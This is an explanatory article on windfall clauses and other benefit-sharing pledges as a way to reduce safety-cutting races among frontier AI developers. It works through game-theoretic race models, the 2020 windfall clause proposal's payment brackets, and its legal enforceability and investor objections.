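# Windfall clauses and benefit-sharing pledges as inducements for AI restraint

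## Why a promise to share the gains might slow a race

A windfall clause is a binding promise by a company developing artificial intelligence (AI) to give away a set share of any future windfall, meaning profits that amount to a noticeable fraction of the world's yearly output. The company would sign the clause before any such profits exist. Windfall clauses are one kind of benefit-sharing proposal, in which the companies or states that stand to gain most from advanced AI agree in advance to share money, ownership or access to the technology.

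*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, lists several reasons people want benefit sharing, including economic growth in poorer countries and the wish of many states to build their own AI. Another reason is strategic, since those who expect a share of the gains have less to fear from losing an AI race. This depends on the claim that frontier developers, the companies and state projects that build the most capable systems, race partly because the winner may take most of the gains. A promise to share could then make restraint easier to accept, where restraint means slowing or pausing one's own AI development, or making it safer, at some cost to one's competitive position.

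The claim became more pressing in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development and the heads of several competing American firms voiced support. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), one obstacle to acting on such calls is that each firm may expect its competitors to keep racing even if it holds back.

### How competition wears down safety

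Suppose several companies are working on the same type of system, and each values coming first more than coming second. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how this can lead all of them to cut safety work. If one company moves money and staff from safety to speed, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others do the same. Each company then has roughly the same place in the race as before, but a more dangerous product. Economists call this a collective action problem. All the companies would be better off if they all held back, yet each does better by not holding back, given what it expects of the others. The problem gets worse as the difference between winning and losing grows.

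Drug companies also profit from being early, but they generally do not compete by cutting back on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make a drug company bear much of the cost of an unsafe product. They judged in 2019 that these pressures might be too weak in AI. Customers cannot inspect a complex model for safety, regulators may know little more than customers do, and a large enough accident would cost more than any company could pay.

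Fear of a catastrophe that would hit everyone may not stop a race either. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by the political scientists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which firms may keep racing even when they expect the technology to do more harm than good. A firm that drops out still suffers if a rival causes the catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and try to win.

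Besides the mathematical models, there is a little evidence from an experiment with people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied 338 participants who played a simplified AI race in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately but raised their risk of a setback at the end. Players chose the unsafe option more often when their opponent had just done so and when they were behind. Neither pattern was among the preregistered hypotheses, which concerned the level of risk and players' attitudes to it and were not supported. The effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Because the rules of competition stayed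 the same throughout, the experiment cannot show how a smaller prize would have affected players' choices.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

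A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here *e* stands for enmity and measures the prize gap, the difference between what a team gets by winning safely and what it gets when another team does. It runs from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack read the values in between as percentages, so at 0.4 a rival's safe win is 40% as bad as a disaster. A company that expects to go bankrupt if it comes second has high enmity in this sense, even if its managers are friendly with the competition.

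When every team knows every other team's capability, the winner's safety is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the leader's capability lead over the next team, the laggard. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ to overtake, so winning is worth at most about *s* − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard gains by overtaking only if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses safety of Δ/*e*, because any more would give the laggard a reason to overtake.

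If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. The laggard could win only by cutting its own safety to 0.05. That is worth no more to it than losing, because a safe win by the leader is worth 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 to the laggard, and 0.2 × 0.25 is also 0.05. If losing hurts half as much, so that enmity is 0.4, the same lead gives a safety of 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader takes every precaution.

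To account for varying leads, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and average over the results. If μ is 0.5, so that skimping on precautions can easily outweigh skill, their formula gives two teams an average disaster risk of 83% at full enmity and 67% at half. For five teams, the figures are 92% and 83%. Lower enmity also reduces risk in their versions where teams know only their own capability, or nobody's. A later analysis casts doubt on their best-known result, that teams are safest when they know least. *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that competitors who learn they are far apart may compete less.

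Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technologies, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Promising the losers part of the winnings fits naturally with these proposals, and Bova and colleagues have since modeled a windfall clause mathematically. The original model is still a weak basis for policy, because teams choose how careful to be only once, cannot respond as the race unfolds, and have no option of stopping.

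### Smaller prizes and slower races

A newer model, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), deals with pace directly. It covers three AI companies during a dangerous stretch of development, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its systems more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, but going faster improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, which makes up half of the industry's final value in the main scenario.

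Racing companies in that scenario spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If the prize no longer depends on arriving early, the risk drops to about 12%. A common rule that sets one pace for all three companies, in their joint interest, lowers it to about 6%. The case nearest to a sharing promise is the one in which Gan halves the prize's share of industry value. Capability research then falls to about 8% of computing power and the risk to about 49%.

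These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Gan takes the 75% as an input from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The share of the risk attributed to the prize also depends on which cause of speed is removed first. Removing the contest for the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But each company also ignores the danger its speed creates for the other two, and if one corrects that first, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. A promise to share the prize does nothing to make companies take that danger into account.

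*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds the same relation in a model of two states that choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The model's "winner's advantage", which ranges from 0 to 1, corresponds to the prize gap. As it shrinks, a mutual pause becomes stable even when the states expect less harm from losing control of the technology. In one case, the leader prefers to pause but the laggard races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake, so a promise would have to persuade the laggard.

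Competitors may hold back even without a promise to share the gains. Fudenberg and Koh study two profit-seeking firms that can race or pause at any moment, and that both lose everything in a disaster. When the danger is low, racing is stable, and firms that start level cannot sustain joint restraint. At intermediate danger, either racing or restraint can last. At high danger, mutual racing breaks down because each firm is too afraid of the outcome. This suggests that a promise to share can add most when the danger is too low, or looks too low, to restrain competitors by itself.

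### Who receives the money, and on what condition

A promise that narrows the prize gap can pay the rivals themselves or third parties such as charities or the public. Gan does not model either kind of promise, but the arithmetic extends easily. In the main scenario, each company has an assured value, which it keeps as long as there is no catastrophe, and the prize is worth three times that amount. Suppose the winner must divide half the prize equally among all three companies, itself included. The part still at stake shrinks while each company's assured value grows, so the prize's share of industry value falls from a half to a quarter. If the money goes to charity instead, the assured values do not change, and the winner has to give away two thirds of the prize to reduce the share to a quarter. Paying rivals therefore produces more caution per dollar, at least among companies that care only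 about their own income. Companies that value the charity's work will judge the options differently, which is why Bova and colleagues measure attitudes to the recipients separately, as "donation enmity". Paying rivals also strengthens a competitor and gives the public nothing.

Pledges also differ in whether they require restraint. An unconditional pledge pays out regardless of what the recipients did during the race, so it narrows the prize gap but does not reward restraint. A conditional pledge pays only those who held back. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Two companies compete for a prize of 100. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and nothing goes wrong. If only one races, it wins four times in five, but a disaster destroys the prize one time in five. If both race, the odds are even again and disaster strikes two times in five. The table gives a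 company's average winnings with no promise, with an unconditional promise that the winner pays the loser 25, and with a promise to pay 25 only to a loser that was careful.

| The company | Its rival | No promise | Unconditional | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| is careful | is careful | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| races | is careful | 64 | 52 | 48 |
| is careful | races | 16 | 28 | 32 |
| races | races | 30 | 30 | 30 |

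With no promise, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. With the unconditional pledge, racing is still slightly better, by 52 to 50 against a careful rival and by 30 to 28 against a racing one. With the conditional offer, being careful is better in both cases. The unconditional pledge falls short because it also pays companies that raced and lost, which reduces the risk of racing. A bigger pledge would work, but in this example it would have to exceed about 29, compared with about 22 for the conditional offer. The conditional offer, however, requires somebody to establish whether the loser really was careful.

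Clare and colleagues also distinguish the two ideas when they discuss states, listing access to AI in return for common safety rules separately from measures that make losing less harmful. An offer to a rival can still be conditional. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution*, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange.

The promise also has to be conditional on the right behaviour. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, modelled races in which careful developers could help others that had just acted safely, giving up some of their own progress to do so. Such rewards could make safe conduct prevail, but in several scenarios they also made development faster. Rewarding careful testing therefore may not slow a race, and a promiser who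 wants a pause has to make the reward conditional on pausing.

### Five questions about any promise

Promises to share the gains from AI differ so much in form that it helps to put the same questions to each.

- What does the promiser offer? It may be cash, company shares, use of finished AI systems, or the chips and know-how to build them.
- Who receives it: competitors, allied states, charities, or the public of one country or of the world?
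- On what condition, if any, does the recipient get it?
- What makes the promise believable? The winner of an AI race might become too powerful for any court or government to hold to its word, an instance of what political scientists call a commitment problem.
- What does the promise do to a rival's choices?

The last question is the easiest to neglect, because a promise can be generous and sincere and still leave competitors with good reason to hurry. Even if one company actually holds back, the others may slow down only partly. When one of Gan's three companies cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the industry gets about 27% of the safety gain that the rule would bring if it bound all three.

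## The windfall clause of 2020: its terms and its legal force

The windfall clause began as a brief suggestion in *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on what might follow from machines far more intelligent than people. Bostrom argued that whoever builds such machines should do so for the benefit of all humanity, and suggested that a profit-seeking company could honor that principle by adopting a windfall clause. Shareholders would keep the profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and humanity as a whole would receive the rest.

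The idea then went undeveloped for several years. In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe recalled that researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute liked it but were unsure whether directors could lawfully promise away their shareholders' money. He began working on that question as an intern there in the summer of 2018. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) offered the resulting full proposal, *The Windfall Clause*, as a starting point for debate and wrote that they were "not very confident" companies ought to adopt it. By then O'Keefe worked for the AI company OpenAI, which was also one of the report's funders.

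### What the clause is for

The proposal has four public aims. The money could support people who lose their livelihoods to automation, and it could reduce the inequality that would result if a few companies' shareholders collected most of the gains from AI. It could also make unrest less likely during rapid economic change. Companies that signed would also strengthen the expectation that AI should benefit everyone. A tax could do some of this, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that taxes mostly benefit the country that collects them, whereas a contract can send money anywhere. They do not object to taxation and would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause.

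The list does not include slowing a race. *The Windfall Clause* mentions racing when it discusses a possible harm of the clause, that it might handicap the more public-spirited competitors. The paper comes closest to arguing for restraint when it considers whether the clause would discourage innovation. It says some loss of innovation might be acceptable because innovators do not bear all the harm they cause. That is a reason to accept a smaller reward for winning, but the paper does not consider how a rival would respond to a smaller reward.

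The clause is an unconditional pledge to third parties, so a losing competitor, however careful, would receive only its share of whatever the public gained.

### What a signatory would owe

The sum depends on a company's yearly profit before income tax as a share of gross world product, the combined output of all countries. O'Keefe and colleagues chose a ratio because a profit that looks astonishing today might look ordinary in a much larger economy. They treat a profit as a windfall once it reaches about 1% of world output.

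The rates rise in steps, as in an income tax, and each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket. The paper's brackets are illustrative. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so a company that earned $2 trillion would be earning about 1.7% of it.

| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in dollars | Rate | Owed by a company earning $2 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
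| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% | $160 billion |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% | $0 |

The company would owe $170.8 billion, or about 8.5% of its profit. It would owe less than 1% of a $1.2 trillion profit and about 18% of a $12 trillion profit, which would be a tenth of world output. Existing companies earn far less. Saudi Aramco, the most profitable company of 2018, earned about $111 billion when world output was $85.8 trillion. It would have owed roughly $250 million, and Apple, the second most profitable, would have owed nothing.

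The low first rate serves a legal purpose, since a company that has made small payments for years will find it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound. It also gives recipients time to set up their procedures while little money is at stake. Because the total owed rises gradually through the brackets, a company that earns more always keeps more. If the total jumped at some threshold, a company just below it would have a reason to hold its profits down.

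The clause's rates would shrink the prize in a race only modestly. The top rate is 50% and applies only to the highest slice of profit, so a company would always give away less than half its profit. In Gan's model, a winner would have to give two thirds of the prize to charity to halve the prize's share of what the companies keep, because the gift also reduces the total they keep. A clause intended to change how companies race would need much steeper rates.

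Companies can also influence how much profit they report. A developer in a race has strong reason to spend most of its income on research and computing power, which may leave little profit, so the clause might require no payments until the race was over. In the Future of Life Institute interview, O'Keefe leaned towards basing payments on a company's stock market value instead, since managers have little reason to push their own share price down. But a company could then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

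### Who would receive the money

The other party to the contract would be a "distributor", an organization that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three versions.

The first is a fund whose expert managers make grants to whatever does most for human welfare. Because such a fund would be a tempting target for governments, its managers would come from different countries, more than one of them would have to approve each grant, and the fund could limit what any one country received. An outside body could have the right to sue managers who departed from the fund's purpose.

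The second is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. O'Keefe suggested in the interview that it might be easier to run as many smaller trusts, each serving perhaps 100,000 people. The $170.8 billion in the example would come to about $21 a year for each of eight billion people. Even a company with a profit of $12 trillion would provide only about $270 per person. Those sums would matter to the very poor, but they would not replace a lost salary in a rich country.

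In the third version, specialist teams would use AI to work towards agreed international goals, such as those the United Nations has set for health and poverty, and a supervisory board would divide the money among the teams.

*The Windfall Clause* leaves the choice open, along with questions such as whether each country or each person should get an equal share. It suggests giving companies some say in how the money is spent, to make the arrangement attractive to them. This invites the criticism that the clause rewards chief executives.

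### Why a company might sign early

A company that signs gets some benefits at once, while any payment comes later and may never be owed. The company may gain goodwill among customers, find it easier to recruit researchers who care about the social effects of their work, and face less pressure from governments to tax or seize its profits.

O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the cost of the clause with a company that has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in 2010 dollars. Under their forecast of world output, it would owe about $488 billion a year. They multiply this by the 1% chance and discount it at about 10% a year, which gives an expected cost of about $650 million in 2019. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor in the United States gave in cash in 2015. Their formula discounts slightly too steeply. The usual method gives nearly $1.1 billion,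 which is still small for a very large company.

The result depends heavily on the windfall being unlikely and far away. Suppose instead a company in 2026 sees a 5% chance of earning $2 trillion a year from 2031 onwards. With the same brackets and a 10% discount rate, the promise would cost it about $58 billion. "The Windfall Clause" anticipated this and called the project time-sensitive, because a company with a clear prospect of a windfall has much more to lose by signing.

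O'Keefe and colleagues describe signing as a costly signal of good intentions, yet they also argue that companies can afford to sign because the expected cost is so low. These arguments are in tension, because a promise that costs almost nothing reveals little about the company that makes it. O'Keefe acknowledged in the interview that it is easy to pledge most of a trillion dollars that one does not expect to have. The promise can still be useful if it binds the company later, when keeping it has become expensive, so its usefulness depends largely on its legal force.

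### Whether directors may sign

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a company's directors can promise to give away a large part of its future profits without breaching their duty to manage it on behalf of its shareholders. They concentrate on the law of Delaware, where more large American companies are incorporated than in any other state.

Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts will not overturn a decision if the directors had no personal interest in it, informed themselves properly, and rationally believed that it served the company. Charitable gifts normally pass this test, because goodwill benefits the company even if nobody can put a figure on it. *The Windfall Clause* found no modern case in which an American court had struck down a corporate gift.

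Delaware also requires gifts to be reasonable in size. As a loose guide, its courts look to the federal tax code, which lets companies deduct gifts of up to 10% of their taxable income. In the one Delaware case on the point, a company had agreed to pay for a museum to house its chief executive's art collection. One side valued the gift at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%, and the court let the gift stand without deciding which figure was right.

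A windfall payment could go well beyond 10% of profits. "The Windfall Clause" argues that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, and compares it to the stock options that Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2005. He eventually gained more than $5.3 billion from the options, which would have been an absurd payment for a company worth about $100 million earlier that year. But the options were reasonable when Facebook granted them, because nobody knew how valuable they would become.

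A shareholder might also wait until the windfall arrived and then ask a court to stop the payments. Delaware courts normally expect such a challenge within three years of the original decision, and one court held, in a case about a ten-year shipping contract, that carrying out the contract did not restart that period. Delaware courts are also reluctant to take contractual rights away from an innocent third party, which here would be the distributor.

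This argument is strong for a company that signs early but weaker for a leading developer that signs now, because it relies on a low expected cost. O'Keefe said in the interview that a company very close to the most advanced AI probably could not justify signing to its shareholders. The paper also accepts that a court might treat such an unusual contract differently from an ordinary gift.

They discuss other countries only briefly. Chinese company law encourages businesses to bear social responsibilities, which seems to favor the clause, although none of the authors is an expert on that law. In Britain, according to *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, directors would not breach their duties by agreeing to the clause, but several differences from Delaware law could make it hard to enforce.

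### What a court could do after a breach

Even if a company is allowed to sign a contract, a court may not be able to make it effective. The easiest case is a company that has earned a windfall and refuses to pay, because its profits are on record and the brackets determine how much it owes. A company that wants to avoid paying would do better to act before it earns the windfall, for example by moving its most promising technology to a business that has not signed. English law shows how hard this could be to remedy, and its general principles are similar to those of other common-law countries, including the United States.

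The usual remedy for a broken contract is damages, which aim to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its word. For a future loss, an English court estimates the chance that it would have happened, and awards nothing if that chance is no more than "remote speculation". The distributor would therefore have to persuade a judge that a company with no windfall yet had a real prospect of earning more than 1% of world output. The company would hold the best evidence of that prospect and would have strong reason to deny it existed.

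The distributor could instead ask for specific performance, a court order to do what the contract requires. Judges have discretion over such orders and generally refuse them if money would be an adequate substitute, if the company received nothing in return for its promise, or if the order would force the company to break a contract with a third party that acted in good faith, such as an unsuspecting buyer of the technology. A judge may well consider money an adequate substitute here, since the promise was to pay money.

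With remedies this weak, breaking the promise could be cheaper than keeping it. Suppose a company expects to owe $100 billion under the clause. If it breaks the contract, it will spend $1 billion on legal fees and face a one in five chance of having to pay the full amount, for an expected cost of $21 billion.

O'Keefe and colleagues thought a company would not benefit from selling valuable technology to avoid the clause. The price would count as profit, so part of it would be owed under the clause, and directors who accepted less than the full value would be failing their shareholders. But this assumes that the price reflects the technology's real value. A few large shareholders might know that one division is close to a breakthrough and have the company sell it to an outside business at an ordinary price, paid in the buyer's shares, which the company then hands out to its own shareholders.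 No windfall would appear in the seller's accounts, and when the breakthrough came, the same people would profit from it through a company that never signed the clause. To undo the sale, the distributor would have to prove what the division had been worth, that the seller had known or should have known this, and that the buyer had acted in bad faith.

Better drafting would help with some of these problems. If the distributor takes on duties of its own, such as setting up programs and publicizing the company's part in them, the promise is no longer a pure gift. The contract could leave the valuation of any loss to a panel of experts, although the company would press for experts who doubt that a windfall is likely. Both sides could also state in the contract that a windfall is a realistic prospect. But an English court might refuse to apply that statement if it imposed an enormous penalty for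 a breach that had not yet cost the distributor any money.

The most promising fix is to pledge shares instead of cash. English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something the other side cannot buy elsewhere, and they regard some kinds of shares as unique in this way. The clause could therefore promise a special class of shares that never trades on the market. Issuing the shares at signing would be safer still, because the distributor would already own them and would not need to sue for them.

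How much protection the shares gave would depend on their terms. If the distributor held ordinary shares, it would receive its portion of the buyer's stock in the sale described above, and so would keep a stake in the company that owns the technology. Shares that pay out only when the original company earns a windfall would bring it nothing in that case. But ordinary shares have a cost from the first day, so choosing them would remove much of what makes the clause cheap to sign. No court has yet ruled on a windfall clause of either kind.

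### A winner too powerful to sue

The analysis so far assumes that the company obeys court orders. But a company that owed large sums under the clause would be among the most powerful organizations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it might overwhelm its opponents in court, or bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. This is another case of the commitment problem, because courts can enforce the promise when the company makes it but may no longer be able to when the company has to pay.

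*The Windfall Clause: Distributing the Benefits of AI for the Common Good* suggests several precautions. The contract could choose courts in countries with reliable legal systems and require the company to pay the distributor's lawyers. The distributor could also own part of the company and have access to any AI that would give the company an advantage in litigation.

These measures would help against a rich company that fights hard within the law. In the interview, O'Keefe noted that people sometimes win lawsuits against giant corporations and the United States government. The measures would do little against a company that could ignore a judgment, since share ownership also depends on courts and officials who can enforce it. O'Keefe took this possibility seriously and thought the problem extended well beyond the windfall clause, because people will want other agreements made before advanced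 AI to remain binding afterwards.

A competitor that expects the winner to escape the courts will give the promise little weight. The clause would therefore do least to calm races in which companies expect the winner to become extremely powerful, which are also the races they most fear losing.

### Investors who prefer companies that have not signed

The only objection that O'Keefe and colleagues connect to racing is that signing could make it harder for a company to raise money for development. An investor in a signatory gives up part of the return if that company wins, and so may prefer a competitor that has not signed. If the more responsible companies are the ones that sign, the clause would give an advantage to the less responsible ones.

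Under the illustrative brackets, a company with a profit of $2 trillion keeps about 91.5% of it. If an investor cared only about that outcome and would normally want a 10% stake for a given sum, a signatory would have to offer about 10.9%. This is a handicap, though perhaps not a decisive one, and it would grow quickly under the steeper rates that a clause would need to make much difference to a race.

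*The Windfall Clause* replies that a signatory could pay the distributor in shares, or in bonds that convert to shares when a windfall arrives. The signatory could then sell new investors a class of share with a prior claim on the windfall. The report still calls the objection valid, and says the clause might not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably created harmful incentives.

A former equity analyst disputed this reply in the comments on *FHI Report*, the post that introduced the proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum. The analyst argued that paying in shares changes little, because a company can sell shares to raise cash or use cash to buy shares back. A prior claim matters mainly in a bankruptcy, and a bankrupt company would owe nothing under the clause. Investors pay for the money they expect to receive, and the clause reduces that amount however the company arranges the payments.

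In the one version the analyst found that would protect new investors, the clause applies only to shares that existed when the company signed. But the company could then reduce its obligation by issuing more shares. If it signed with 80 shares and later sold 10 new ones, a 50% rate would fall to about 44% of total profit. A start-up that raised money many times could shrink the part covered by the clause to almost nothing.

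O'Keefe replied that later advice favored shares that rank behind all others, have little value at signing, and are held in a trust from then on. This would make the arrangement simpler and harder to undo. It does not address the analyst's main point, because investors still would not receive the windfall money that goes to the trust.

The analyst also worried that the clause would stop worthwhile investments by making them less profitable. People who want AI development to slow down might welcome less investment, provided that it falls across the whole industry. If only some companies sign, the money can move to the others. Another commenter suggested that companies might sign on condition that their competitors did too. O'Keefe thought such a pact could conflict with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

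### Whether any developer has signed

As of late 2026, there is no public record of any frontier developer signing a windfall clause. The closest equivalent among the leading companies was OpenAI's profit cap, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite as a precedent.

The lack of signatories fits the account of incentives in "The Windfall Clause". A company with little chance of a windfall risks little money by signing, but its promise is unlikely to pay out. The promises worth most to the public would come from the few companies with a real chance of a windfall, and signing has become more expensive for them as that chance has grown.

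## Whether a windfall clause would make competitors more careful

The rates in the 2020 proposal would shrink the prize for winning only modestly, but Bova and colleagues consider clauses of any strength, up to a promise of the entire windfall. They add such a clause to the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman and find that it makes firms more careful, and that in many cases firms do best by promising everything. These results depend heavily on what competitors think of the causes that would receive the money.

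### Adding a pledge to the race model

In the race model, a winner with safety *s* receives *s* on average, and a loser receives (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. Bova and colleagues add the pledged share, τ, which is the fraction of the prize that the winner gives away, and donation enmity, *w*, which is how much a firm discounts that money because of where it goes. Donation enmity uses the same scale as enmity. At 0, a firm values a donated dollar as much as one it keeps; at 0.3, it values the donated dollar at 70 cents; and at 1, it gets nothing out of the donation, just as it would get nothing after a disaster.

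A safe winner keeps 1 − τ of the prize and values the donations at τ(1 − *w*), for a total of 1 − τ*w*. The loser values the donations as the winner does, but it values the money that the winner keeps at (1 − τ)(1 − *e*), so its total is 1 − τ*w* − (1 − τ)*e*.

Behavior in the race depends on how the loser's payoff compares with the winner's. Dividing one by the other gives

1 − *e* × (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*w*).

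Without a clause the ratio is 1 − *e*. Firms therefore act as if the clause had multiplied their enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*w*). The clause also multiplies the payoffs from winning and losing by 1 − τ*w*, but this doesn't affect how careful firms are because the factor is the same for both.

Suppose enmity is 0.5, donation enmity is 0.3 and the winner gives away half the prize. Enmity is multiplied by 0.5/0.85, or about 0.59, so effective enmity falls to about 0.29. If the winner gives away everything, effective enmity falls to zero. Winner and loser then both get only the same satisfaction of seeing the money donated, so the laggard has no reason to cut precautions to overtake.

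If *w* is 1, however, the factor is 1 for any pledge of less than the whole prize. If firms get nothing from the donations, they race exactly as they did before, but for a smaller prize.

### Signing before anyone is ahead

The paper's main case has two firms, an enmity of 0.5, and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2. This race is fairly safe because leads are often large. The leader takes every precaution when it is ahead by at least 0.5, which happens 56% of the time. In the remaining races its safety averages about 0.48, so the overall risk of disaster is about 23%. Each firm has an even chance of winning, and losing is worth half as much as winning, so a firm's average payoff is 0.75 if there is no disaster. Multiplying by the 0.77 chance of avoiding disaster gives an expected payoff of about 0.58.

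If both firms pledge the whole prize before either knows its capability, the risk of disaster falls to zero and each firm receives 1 − *w*, whoever wins. That is better than 0.58 if donation enmity (*w*) is below about 0.42. The table applies the same formulas to smaller pledges, for causes the firms like fairly well (*w* = 0.3) and causes they mostly do not (*w* = 0.6).

| Pledged share | Disaster risk, *w* = 0.3 | Payoff, *w* = 0.3 | Disaster risk, *w* = 0.6 | Payoff, *w* = 0.6 |
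| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23% | 0.58 | 23% | 0.58 |
| 25% | 19% | 0.60 | 20% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 14% | 0.62 | 17% | 0.48 |
| 75% | 8% | 0.66 | 11% | 0.43 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.70 | 0% | 0.40 |

When donation enmity is 0.3, every increase in the pledge makes the firms better off, because the extra safety is worth more to them than the money they give up. At 0.6, larger pledges still reduce the risk, but they leave the firms worse off, so the firms would not sign voluntarily.

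Under the 2020 proposal's illustrative brackets, a company with a profit of $2 trillion would give away about 8.5% of it. In this race, with *w* at 0.3, a pledge of that size lowers the risk of disaster only from 22.9% to 21.6%.

Without a clause, the winner in the main case gets 0.77 on average and the loser 0.39. With a full pledge and *w* at 0.3, both get 0.70. The pledge raises the average payoff, but the whole gain goes to the loser, and the winner is slightly worse off. An early clause is largely insurance against losing, and firms agree to it most willingly while neither knows which of them will lose.

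### Signing once there is a leader

Firms might instead agree on a clause after they learn one another's capabilities, which Bova and colleagues call a late clause. If the leader is ahead by 0.25 and enmity is 0.5, its safety without a clause is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, and its payoff is also 0.5. To make full safety possible, the clause has to halve enmity. If *w* is 0.3, this requires (1 − τ)/(1 − 0.3τ) = 0.5, so τ must be about 59%.

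With that pledge, the leader takes every precaution and wins without a disaster. The leader's payoff rises from 0.5 to 1 − 0.59 × 0.3, or about 0.82, and the laggard's rises from 0.25 to about 0.62. The general formula for the pledge is (1 − *s*)/(1 − *ws*), where *s* is the leader's safety without a clause. This pledge is also best for the leader, since a larger one would give away more money without making the leader any safer.

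The leader gains from this pledge whenever donation enmity is below 1/(1 + *s*), which is about 0.67 in the example. But a weak clause can be worse than none if the firms value donating to the cause less than half as much as keeping the money. With *w* at 0.6, a 30% pledge would lower the leader's payoff from 0.5 to 0.48, while a 71% pledge would raise it to 0.57.

Bova and colleagues conclude from the late clause that an early one is credible, because firms that learn where they stand would still prefer the clause they signed to having none. Their formulas support this only for close races. A leader that can already take every precaution is worse off under any clause that costs it something, and 56% of leaders are in that position in the main case. If both firms had pledged everything early, with *w* at 0.3, the leader would prefer to be free of the pledge whenever its safety without one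 would exceed 0.7, which happens in about 68% of races. The pledge would then depend on enforcing the contract, with all the legal weaknesses of such contracts.

### Why dangerous races make the clause more attractive

A full pledge gives every firm a certain payoff of 1 − *w*, where *w* is donation enmity, so the highest donation enmity at which firms will sign is 1 minus the payoff they expect without a clause. Anything that lowers their expected payoff from the race therefore makes them more willing to sign. In the main case, which has two firms, the limit is 0.42. It rises to about 0.54 with three firms and about 0.67 with five. With two firms, the limit is 0.71 if they regard losing as no better than disaster, and 0.75 if they are so close in capability that the risk of disaster is 67%.

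With three or more firms, the limit is higher than enmity. Such firms would sign even though they would rather see a competitor win and keep the money than have it donated, because the clause removes so much danger.

Firms' readiness to sign is partly unrelated to danger. If disaster were impossible, two firms with an enmity of 0.5 would each have an expected payoff of 0.75, and would still sign a full pledge for any donation enmity below 0.25. Adding competitors also lowers each firm's chance of winning, so insurance against losing becomes more valuable even if the race is no more dangerous.

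The finding also assumes that firms see the danger. A company that thinks its precautions are already good enough will expect a high payoff from the race and decide the clause isn't worth signing. Bova and colleagues advise policymakers against making a race more dangerous to encourage signing, since the negotiations might fail.

### How much the result depends on its assumptions

The clause in the model takes effect only if every competitor signs. Bova and colleagues borrow this condition from assurance contracts, in which people promise to pay for a shared good only if enough others do. The condition removes the temptation to leave the sacrifice to others, but it also lets any one competitor block the agreement. If only the leader in the late example signed its 59% pledge, its safety would rise from 0.5 to about 0.65, instead of to 1 as it does when both sign, because the laggard could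 still keep the whole prize by overtaking.

Doubt about payment has a similar effect. If both firms think the winner has an even chance of paying, a 59% pledge works like a 29% pledge, and safety again reaches only about 0.65. The model also leaves out investors, who would have little reason to fund a company that had pledged its entire windfall.

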